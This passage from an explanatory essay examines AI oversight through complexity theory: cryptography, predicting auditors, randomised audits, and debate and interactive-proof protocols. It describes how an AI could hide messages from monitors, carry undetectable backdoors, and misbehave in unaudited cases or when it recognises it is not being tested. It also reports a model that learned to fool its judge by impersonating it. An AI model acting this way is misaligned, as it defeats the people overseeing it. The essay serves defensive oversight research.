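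### Warnings about cryptography in use

A separate set of discoveries may matter sooner. On 2 December, three US government bodies (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They haven't published their methods or named the affected systems.

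In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, tried to work out which systems they meant. He points out that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but still accepts RSA, which relies on factoring. He infers that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA reported no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

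The list alone is weak evidence, because the NSA's older rules already excluded 256-bit curves. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, while the former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the warnings. *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

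Cryptographers call a scheme "broken" if an attack on it is clearly faster than its designers promised. An attack taking 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ would qualify, but the billion machines from the earlier example would still need about 40,000 years to run it. The government's wording would fit an attack like this, or one that only a few very rich organisations could afford. If the attack works on a noticeable share of keys for some curve, the random self-reduction extends it to all keys for that curve.

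Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the discoveries show that an AI can solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. This matters more for secrecy than for most uses of hardness, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them once a method exists. One precaution is to combine two systems that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, usually together with an older algorithm.

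### Getting round the mathematics

Even if the mathematical problem behind a cipher stays hard, an attacker may not have to solve it. Soghoian recalls Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that became public in 2014. It let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords, without breaking any cipher.

Cryptographic designs can also fail while the problem they rely on remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Olejnik and Naskrecki had AI agents generate and test possible attacks on published designs, and eight of the designs failed. One was an electronic voting protocol meant to prevent coercion by stopping voters from proving how they had voted. In every case the flaw was in how the design used a hard problem, so the attack didn't have to solve the problem.

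This limits what encryption can do to contain an AI. Encryption can protect a file from an AI that has no access to the key, but not from one that runs on a computer where someone has already unlocked the file, or that can persuade an employee to unlock it.

### When the overseer is the one locked out

An overseer can use cryptography to protect a model's parameters from theft, reject altered software and keep the choice of random audits unpredictable. But AI agents can also use it to hide the contents of their messages to each other. If the encryption is sound and the overseer doesn't have the key, no efficient test can distinguish the messages from random bits, so a more capable monitor would learn no more about their contents than a simple one. The overseer can still see that the agents are exchanging unexplained data, and can block the exchange or insist on holding all the keys.

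Hiding can also be harder to notice than this. Some theorems show that certain hidden behaviour in a trained model is infeasible to detect by inspection, assuming that secure digital signatures exist or that particular lattice problems are hard. (Hardness can similarly hide a flaw in an argument.)

These theorems are a more serious obstacle than the containment proof because they involve someone deliberately producing a case that is hard to check, as a cryptographer does when choosing a key. But they show only that hiding such behaviour is possible, not that ordinary training produces it. They also apply to an inspector who receives a finished model. An overseer who controls the training code and data may be able to stop anyone from hiding the behaviour, and one who restricts what the model can do may limit the damage without finding the hidden behaviour.

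The conditions that make strong encryption possible also make this kind of hiding possible. In Algorithmica, a computer could efficiently find an input that made a model misbehave, if the input was short and the misbehaviour was easy to recognise. But an AI could break the overseer's passwords and encrypted files just as easily.

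## Predicting an overseer

An AI that can't read an overseer's encrypted files may still be able to predict what the overseer will do. If it knew which of its actions the overseer would check, it could behave well in those cases and do as it liked in the others. Only randomness gives an overseer much protection against such predictions, because nobody can foresee a random choice. People give two other reasons to think the predictions must fail: an overseer who learns of a prediction can act differently, and reasoning about what others believe is computationally hard. Neither gives much protection.

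### Falsifying a forecast

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) tried to prove that no forecaster, however well informed, can predict certain choices. He considered people whose main aim is to prove a forecaster wrong. They can sometimes infer the forecast without hearing it. If an insurer turns down a driver, for example, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result.

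Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether Mia will turn left or right, and Mia wants to do the opposite of what the forecaster expects. She knows everything the forecaster knows about her and has time to work out what follows from it.

1. Assume that this information is true and implies that Mia will turn left.
2. Mia works this out too, so she knows what the forecaster expects.
3. She turns right.
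4. True information has now led to a false conclusion, which is impossible. So the information can't imply that she will turn left and, by the same reasoning, it can't imply that she will turn right.

Keeping the forecast secret makes no difference, because Mia reconstructs it. The forecaster also can't allow for her contrariness by reversing the forecast, because she reconstructs the reversal too.

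In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's proof assumes, without saying so, that the forecaster and Mia can both finish their calculations in time. They saw no reason to believe that this is possible. To predict Mia, the forecaster has to work out what she will calculate, which includes her reconstruction of the forecaster's own calculation, so how much computing each of them needs depends on how much the other does. If only the forecaster finishes in time, Mia never learns the forecast and it comes true. If the forecaster doesn't finish, the forecaster can only guess. Neither case produces Scriven's contradiction. Letting Mia wait until she has finished doesn't rescue the proof, because the forecaster could wait too, and then neither would ever stop calculating.

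Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker conclusion that for every forecaster there is some possible person who would defeat it. It doesn't follow that a single person would defeat every forecaster, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

### The contrarian program

Computer scientists can make the weaker conclusion exact with a *diagonal argument*, the method Turing used for the halting problem. Let P be any program that reads another program's text and always outputs, within an hour, a prediction of whether that program will print "left" or "right".

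1. Write a program D that contains a copy of P and can reproduce its own text, which is a standard programming trick.
2. D runs P on D's text and waits for the answer.
3. If P answers "left", D prints "right". If P answers "right", D prints "left".
4. P is therefore wrong about D.

D takes the hour that P takes, plus a moment to reverse P's answer. So no program that takes an hour can correctly predict every program that runs for slightly longer than an hour, and the same is true for any other time limit.

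A second predictor with three hours can predict D by running it and reporting the result. D can't reverse this forecast, because it contains a copy of P, not of the second predictor. Someone could write a new contrarian program around the second predictor, but that program would need slightly more than three hours. As in Lewis and Richardson's reply, whichever side can compute for longer has the advantage.

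Brcic and Yampolskiy note that most impossibility proofs about deduction rely on diagonal arguments. They also list limits that David Wolpert proved on any device's predictions of a world that contains the device. A later extension of that work holds that nothing inside the universe can model the whole universe. These results rule out perfect foresight about everything, but to avoid an audit, an AI needs to foresee only the audit.

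### Why a slower overseer is not protected

Suppose an AI can predict in a second which files a reviewer will open tomorrow. The reviewer doesn't see the forecast and, unlike Mia, couldn't work it out herself, even in a lifetime. She opens the files that look odd and, unlike D, isn't trying to do the opposite of what anyone expects. The AI could therefore predict her choices correctly every day without contradiction.

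Many overseers are predictable by design. A written policy on which actions need approval is fairer and easier to follow than a reviewer's whim, but anyone who knows the policy can predict the outcome. An overseer that is itself a program can be even more predictable. If the monitored AI has a copy of it, the AI can test each possible action on the copy to see which ones pass, much as the attackers in Go used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

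Even an overseer who sees the forecasts can't always falsify all of them. Scriven points out that someone with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different forecasts. An overseer who can only audit or not audit has two options, so if two AIs make opposite forecasts, one of them will be right.

Groups may even make a published forecast come true. The economist Herbert Simon showed, in a result Scriven discusses, that a forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions. Suppose that when the forecaster predicts that a share *x* of the staff will attend a meeting, a share 0.7 − 0.4*x* attends. A forecast of 50% then comes true, because 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Scriven objects that this fails if the reaction jumps suddenly, for example if some of a candidate's supporters switch their votes as soon as a forecast puts the candidate above 50%.

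### Beliefs about beliefs

To predict a reviewer, an AI might reason about what she believes, including her beliefs about the AI. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) starts from the paradox that people seem to use theory of mind every day, yet many cognitive scientists believe that doing so requires solving intractable problems.

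In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look for it in the basket. Van de Pol and colleagues turn such stories into a general problem. An instance consists of a starting situation, a list of actions and a statement such as "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket", and the task is to decide whether the statement is true after the actions.

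The starting situation is a set of possible worlds and a record of which worlds each person considers possible. An action can involve several possible events. As far as Sally knows, the marble may have moved or stayed where it was. Each action can therefore multiply the number of worlds.

This makes the problem hard even when only one person has beliefs and has no beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Anne tosses 30 coins while Sally is away. Each toss doubles the number of outcomes Sally considers possible, giving about a billion. If each coin stands for a variable in a 3-SAT formula, deciding whether Sally thinks the coins might satisfy the formula is the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution. With more people, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

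*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018), the fuller version of the analysis, found no evidence that nesting, as in "you believe that I believe that you believe", makes the problem intractable. Many researchers had blamed the difficulty on nesting. People do get noticeably worse at nested tasks from about the fourth level, but the reason may be something other than intractability, such as limited working memory.

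The problem becomes tractable when there are few actions and each has few possible events. Limiting only one of these numbers isn't enough. With *u* actions and at most *e* events per action, the number of worlds grows by a factor of at most *e*^*u*. Five actions with two possible events each give a factor of 32, while 50 such actions give about 10¹⁵.

Van de Pol and colleagues suggest that everyday situations often keep both numbers small, though they say this needs testing. They also warn that an intractable model may be too general, because it includes tasks that people never perform. This seems the right response to a hardness result about something people do every day. Guerzhoy similarly objects that the proof of the Ingenia theorem, which van Rooij co-wrote, covers far more than human behaviour.

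The PSPACE result therefore gives an overseer little protection. Whether a reviewer will notice a changed file depends on a few events, which an AI can enumerate as easily as a person can. The AI may not need to reason about her beliefs if it can predict her well enough from her past choices.

### How well models predict people's choices

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, from *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur gives a probability for each option a person might choose next. Its score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better.

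On people whose data was not used to train it, Centaur scored 0.44, while the specialised models that psychologists had built for each experiment scored 0.56. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to always giving the actual choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44), and 0.56 is equivalent to 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better on data from another team's version of one experiment, which used a story about magic carpets instead of the usual one about spaceships.

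In four economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's choices but only 35% of an artificial player's. Someone who can predict people may therefore need a different model to predict an AI overseer.

Critics argued that Centaur relies on shortcuts. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did not follow the order, and it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four experiments. Given only the list of past choices, it still beat them in two. But its predictions got worse in every test, so it had been using some of the missing information.

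Oh and Gobet answer part of this criticism in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). They trained similar models and then hid what the participants had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving the choices and the layout of the text. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain how well such models predict.

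Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) stresses that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but an AI trying to avoid an audit can use predictions of the auditor's behaviour without being able to explain it.

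A model can predict most of a person's choices and still miss the important ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two rates swap after 50 rounds. Predicting that a player will repeat their last choice is usually right, but it misses every switch. When Centaur played the game itself, in some runs it never switched machines. An AI that predicted a reviewer in this way could be right for months and still fail to predict when she would become suspicious.

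Larger models may not be much better at predicting people's choices in familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. With enough adjustable parameters in the added training, a model with 0.6 billion matched their copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, so they may have been near a limit. Some of the remaining error may be randomness in people's choices, which no amount of computing can remove, but the training method could also be the limit. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the same models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. A more capable AI's main advantage might therefore be in predicting an overseer who faces something new.

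Predicting one particular person's opinions from a profile is harder. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested how well language models could answer questions as real individuals would, given detailed information about each person. The average correlation with the person's own answers was only 0.20, so the models accounted for about 4% of the variation. An earlier study based on two-hour interviews had more encouraging results. Its models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when asked again, but the data are not public.

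Training a model specifically to predict human behaviour helps. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Chiron, a model trained on records such as questionnaires and online posts. Across 29 domains, Chiron correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of individuals' answers and choices, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. It also predicted the direction of 90.5% of the effects in experiments it had not seen, which fits the idea that groups are easier to predict than individuals.

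None of these studies covers an AI that works with the same reviewer for a year. Such an AI might see thousands of her decisions about one kind of case, which is much better evidence than her answers to a questionnaire. It also wouldn't need to predict her very accurately.

### What a forecast of audits is worth

Suppose an AI gains 1 from a violation that nobody audits and loses 9 from one that the overseer does audit. If the overseer audits a share *q* of cases, a violation is worth on average

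(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 1 − 10*q*.

This is negative whenever *q* is above 10%. An overseer who audits 20% of cases deters an AI that knows only the overall rate, because the AI would lose an average of 1 per violation.

Now suppose the AI can sort the cases into two equal groups, with a 5% chance of an audit in one and a 35% chance in the other. The overall audit rate is still 20%, but a violation is worth 0.5 in the first group and −2.5 in the second. The AI again has an incentive to violate the rules in the first group, which is half of all cases.

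An AI can gain from breaking rules even if it predicts individual audits rather poorly. Suppose an overseer audits 20 of 100 cases, and the AI gains 1 from each unaudited violation and loses 9 from each audited one. The AI labels 78 cases "safe" and violates the rules in all of them. The overseer audits six of these, so the AI gains 72 and loses 54, a net gain of 18 even though it failed to foresee 30% of the audits. The odds of an audit are 1 to 4 across all cases, and they must be below 1 to 9 among the cases labeled "safe" for the AI to gain overall. The label must therefore be more than 2.25 times as common among unaudited cases as among audited ones. Here it is three times as common (90% against 30%).

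An overseer's habits can also make audits predictable. People who try to choose at random tend to avoid repeating themselves. If an overseer audits 20% of days but never two days in a row, misbehavior on the day after an audit is always safe from an audit that day.

| What the AI can tell | Cases in which it violates (out of 100) | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate of 20% | 0 | 0 |
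| Which cases it labels "safe", with the errors above | 78 | 18 |
| Which days follow an audit | 20 | 20 |
| Which cases have a 5% risk and which 35% | 50 | 25 |
| Exactly which cases the overseer will audit | 80 | 80 |

An overseer can remove the incentive without doing more audits. Auditing 12% of the low-risk group and 28% of the high-risk group takes the same effort as auditing 5% and 35%, but keeps both rates above 10%. Overseers can therefore still audit suspicious cases more often, as long as every auditable case has a high enough chance of being chosen.

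The minimum chance has to hold for whatever groups of cases the AI can distinguish, and the overseer may not know what those are. The overseer can solve this problem by drawing the cases with a secure pseudorandom generator whose seed the AI can't obtain, and only after the AI has acted. If every case has a 20% chance of being drawn, no efficient method can then find a group of cases with a noticeably lower chance. This protection doesn't require the overseer to be cleverer than the AI or to have more computing power. It is also much stronger than relying on a person's moods or chaos in the brain to make them hard to predict, because nobody knows how much of a person's behaviour is really unpredictable.

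Scriven gave similar advice to people who can't reconstruct a forecast. If someone chooses at random among *n* equally likely options, the forecaster has only a 1/*n* chance of predicting the choice, so having more options helps. In his Cold War example, a defender can protect one city, with a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five possible targets, it succeeds 15% of the time. An overseer could similarly vary what each audit examines, so that an AI can't prepare for one particular check.

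### What randomness does not hide

Random selection doesn't conceal the overall audit rate. After seeing which of 1,000 past cases the overseer audited, an AI can estimate a 20% rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Auditing only 8% of cases and hoping the AI won't notice is therefore risky, because each violation is then worth 0.2 to the AI on average. If the rate is high enough to deter violations, the overseer loses nothing by publishing it.

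The calculation also assumes that an audit always finds the violation. If auditors recognise only 40% of the violations they examine, auditing 20% of cases catches 8% of violations, which is too few to deter them. If auditors recognised 60%, the same audits would catch 12%, which is enough.

Larger stakes require more audits. If the AI would gain 81 from a violation instead of 1, and would still lose 9 if caught, the overseer would have to audit more than 90% of cases. When an action could do irreversible damage, requiring approval beforehand is safer than relying on the threat of an audit afterwards.

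Scriven also noted that someone who secretly knows how to predict an opponent should save that knowledge for a very large gain, because using it can reveal it. An AI that had found a pattern in the overseer's audits might therefore behave perfectly in thousands of low-stakes cases. A clean record wouldn't show that the audits were unpredictable, so overseers need to know how the cases are chosen.

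### Telling a test from real use

Overseers also test AIs in artificial situations, where misbehaviour does no harm. An AI that can recognise tests has the same advantage as one that can foresee audits. Researchers have found that some leading models can tell tests from real use considerably better than chance.

How well any AI could do this is a statistical question. Suppose 20% of an AI's tasks are tests, so the odds that a given task is a test start at 1 to 4, and the AI gains or loses the same amounts as in the audit example. Suppose also that spelling mistakes are twice as common in real requests as in tests. Seeing one changes the odds to 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%, which is still enough to deter the AI. If it then notices a second, independent clue of the same strength, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%, and misbehaving becomes worthwhile. Several clues that are each too weak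 to change the AI's behavior can change it together.

If tests and real tasks had exactly the same distribution, no clue would change the odds that a given task is a test, however capable the AI was. An overseer can get closer to this by building tests from real requests instead of inventing them. The tests must also continue alongside real use. If they make up only one task in 1,000, an AI that knows this doesn't need clues, because the chance is already far below 10%.

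Rare opportunities are the hardest for an overseer to imitate in a test. An overseer with a million ordinary requests can copy their style and mistakes, but may have no real example of an AI getting the chance to steal its own parameters. The overseer has to invent most of a test of that situation, so an AI may find more clues that it is being tested than it would in a test about ordinary work.

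## Checking the claims of a more capable system

An audit protects an overseer only if the auditor can recognise a violation, and some work is too difficult for any available auditor to reproduce. A more capable AI also has more ways to make a false claim look right. Yet complexity theorists have shown that a weak checker can verify a far more powerful system's answers to a surprisingly wide range of questions. How much this helps an overseer depends on whether the claim can be stated precisely and whether anyone can find the flaw in a false argument.

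### Checking without finding

For problems in NP, such as exam timetabling, checking an AI's solution takes little work, however clever or dishonest the AI is.

This works only for claims that something exists. If the AI claims that no timetable avoids clashes, there may be no short proof to check. A SAT solver can write out a proof that a formula has no solution, but if the formula requires seating more guests than there are chairs, one to a chair, every proof in the basic format is exponentially long. Many of the claims an overseer cares about are of this kind, such as the claim that a program has no flaw or that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a forbidden state.

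In an *interactive proof*, a weak *verifier* checks a claim by putting random questions to a powerful *prover* it doesn't trust. This can work when reading a proof wouldn't help. For example, someone who can't tell red from green can still check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. They show the friend the balls, hide them, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

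### A sum the verifier doesn't have to do

The *sum-check protocol* uses random questions to check arithmetic. For example, g(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + *xy* takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 3 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, so the total is 5. A verifier could easily compute this sum, but a sum over 100 such variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The protocol leaves the adding to the prover and deals with one variable at a time. All the arithmetic here is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 is kept.

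1. The prover states a total and sends a formula in *x* alone, which should be g(*x*, 0) + g(*x*, 1) = 3*x* + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total, then picks a random *x* from 0 to 100.
3. The prover sends a formula in *y* alone, which should be g with the chosen *x* filled in.
4. The verifier checks that this formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the first formula's value at the chosen *x*, then picks a random *y*.
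5. The verifier works out g at the two chosen numbers and compares the result with the second formula.

Suppose the verifier happens to pick *x* = 7 and *y* = 20.

| Step | Honest prover | Prover who claims 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First formula | 3*x* + 1 | 4*x* + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Value at *x* = 7 | 22 | 29 |
| Second formula | 8*y* + 7 | 15*y* + 7 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 7 + 22 = 29 |
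| Value at *y* = 20 | 167, or 66 | 307, or 4 |
| True g(7, 20) | 66, so accept | 66, so reject |

A prover who claims a false total can't send the true first formula, because its values add up to 5, the true total. Each formula must be a straight line, and two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. Unless the verifier picks that value, the prover has to defend another false number in the second round, where the same limit applies. A false total therefore survives the two random draws with a probability of at most 2/101, however much computing power the prover has.

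The same method can check that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. The condition "A or not B or C" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *c*), which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Multiplying these scores for each setting of the variables and adding up the products gives the number of solutions. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds. If each variable appears in at most ten conditions and the modulus is a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁷.

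Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE and for no others, a result written as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes Bylander's planning problem, so a sufficiently powerful AI could convince an overseer that a forbidden state is unreachable, even if the overseer could never work that out alone. The AI would still have to do the computation, which may take exponential time. For computations that take polynomial time, theorists have found *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which the prover's work is also polynomial and the verifier's is much less.

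### Why human judgement breaks the proof

In the last step, the verifier could evaluate g at 7 and 20, although the original sum contained only 0s and 1s, because g is a formula. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers an AI that drafts laws or contracts, where the standard of correctness is human judgement. A lawyer can decide whether a clause is acceptable, but nobody has a formula for the lawyer's opinion. IP = PSPACE is false in general for computations that consult a *black box* of this kind.

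Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, recover part of the result. Suppose a conclusion rests on a million human judgements. If reversing any one of them would reverse the conclusion, a verifier has to check them all. But if the conclusion would stand despite errors in any 1% of them, spot checks are enough, and the number of human answers the verifier needs depends on that 1% rather than on the million. In their most efficient protocol, this guarantee holds only against provers limited to polynomial time.

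### Two systems and a judge

A second AI can restore the full power of interactive proofs, even with a human judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue against each other, with a person deciding who wins. A judge alone can answer questions in P, and a judge who can check one AI's solution can answer questions in NP. Each further round of argument and rebuttal widens the range of questions, and with polynomially many rounds and perfect play, the judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE.

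For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. In fact there are six, and Bob knows it.

1. Alice says that four of them are in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob challenges the second claim, because that range contains only 11 and 13.
2. Alice says that there is one in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob challenges the second claim.
3. Alice says that there is one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the second claim.
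4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15, the judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test a single number at the end. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds, but the debaters would have to know how many of roughly 10³⁰ numbers are prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge can read even less. If debate can settle a question about an input of *n* bits, it can do so with the judge reading only about log *n* bits.

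These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For real AIs, Irving and colleagues rely on a claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they acknowledge that only experiments can show where this is true. In their early experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, also a program, that saw nothing else. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could lie about a pixel, which favored the honest side. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits, but when the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

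### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that when people acted as the debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments* and had no remedy for them.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a number *x* is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor *x* to find out which. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten, and they continue for about 300 rounds. If Bob guesses wrong even once, everything Alice says from then on is true,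 and she wins. His chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

In this example, Bob could show the judge the fast test, but often a debater has good reason to think a conclusion is false and no separate proof. The judge also can't rule against Alice just because Bob failed to find a flaw, since she would make the same moves if *x* were prime.

Alice's strategy takes almost no computation, while Bob faces a problem that cryptographers chose for its difficulty. Complexity favours the deceiver here because the dishonest side chose the problem instance. For the same reason, someone can plant behaviour in a model that inspection won't find.

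### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that if the full argument has *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*.

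The debate protocol also allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose an AI reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. The AI has to predict what share of raters would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If an opposing AI objects, raters assess that study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

For this version, the number of ratings grows with the square of *K*, which measures how strongly small shifts in people's judgements can affect the conclusion. The number is constant for a fixed *K*, but it can still be large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a sharper analysis might reduce this.

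The protocol also needs debaters that can predict human judgements very accurately, and an argument short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation an AI can follow quickly may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. Debaters would then have to return to exploring one branch at a time, which is when obfuscation arises.

### Asking for probabilities

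In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a 90% probability. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is zero. She can't do better unless she knows where the factor is. So it no longer helps her to hide the flaw from everyone, including herself.

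The first of the main theorem's two parts is that Bob can keep any dishonest Alice's average reward low, using more computing power than she does but not vastly more. His work increases by a factor of 64 with two claims per step and by a factor of about a billion with ten.

Second, an honest Alice can earn a higher reward if she knows whether each smaller claim is true and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most of them did is 4-stable. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct is only 100-stable, because a 1% risk at each step could add up to certain failure.

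The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Engineers make the same choice when they refuse programs they can't verify. This protects the overseer but loses some useful arguments. Stability also affects how much work the protocol requires. With *d* levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and Bob's work grows with the inverse square of the error he can allow. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, allowing an error only as large as that reward multiplies his work by more than 10¹³. Proofs in this area are also easy to get wrong. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three additional authors found and fixed.

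### Experiments with weaker judges

The theorems describe what perfect or nearly perfect debaters could achieve. Recent experiments have tested how real AIs do with judges weaker than themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming or logic problems and a second copy of that model criticised the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how many more points the judge scored with debate than when it heard only from the model that proposed the solution. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

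| Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can measure both conditions before relying on a debate. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

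Debate also helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, did not help. The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

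In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed claims about Covid and the climate with help from either a single adviser or a debate. The single adviser helped more than the debate when the adviser argued for the truth, but made the judges much less accurate when it didn't. An overseer who doesn't know whether their adviser is arguing for the truth should prefer the debate.

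The most ambitious test used debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. When a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy held up and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

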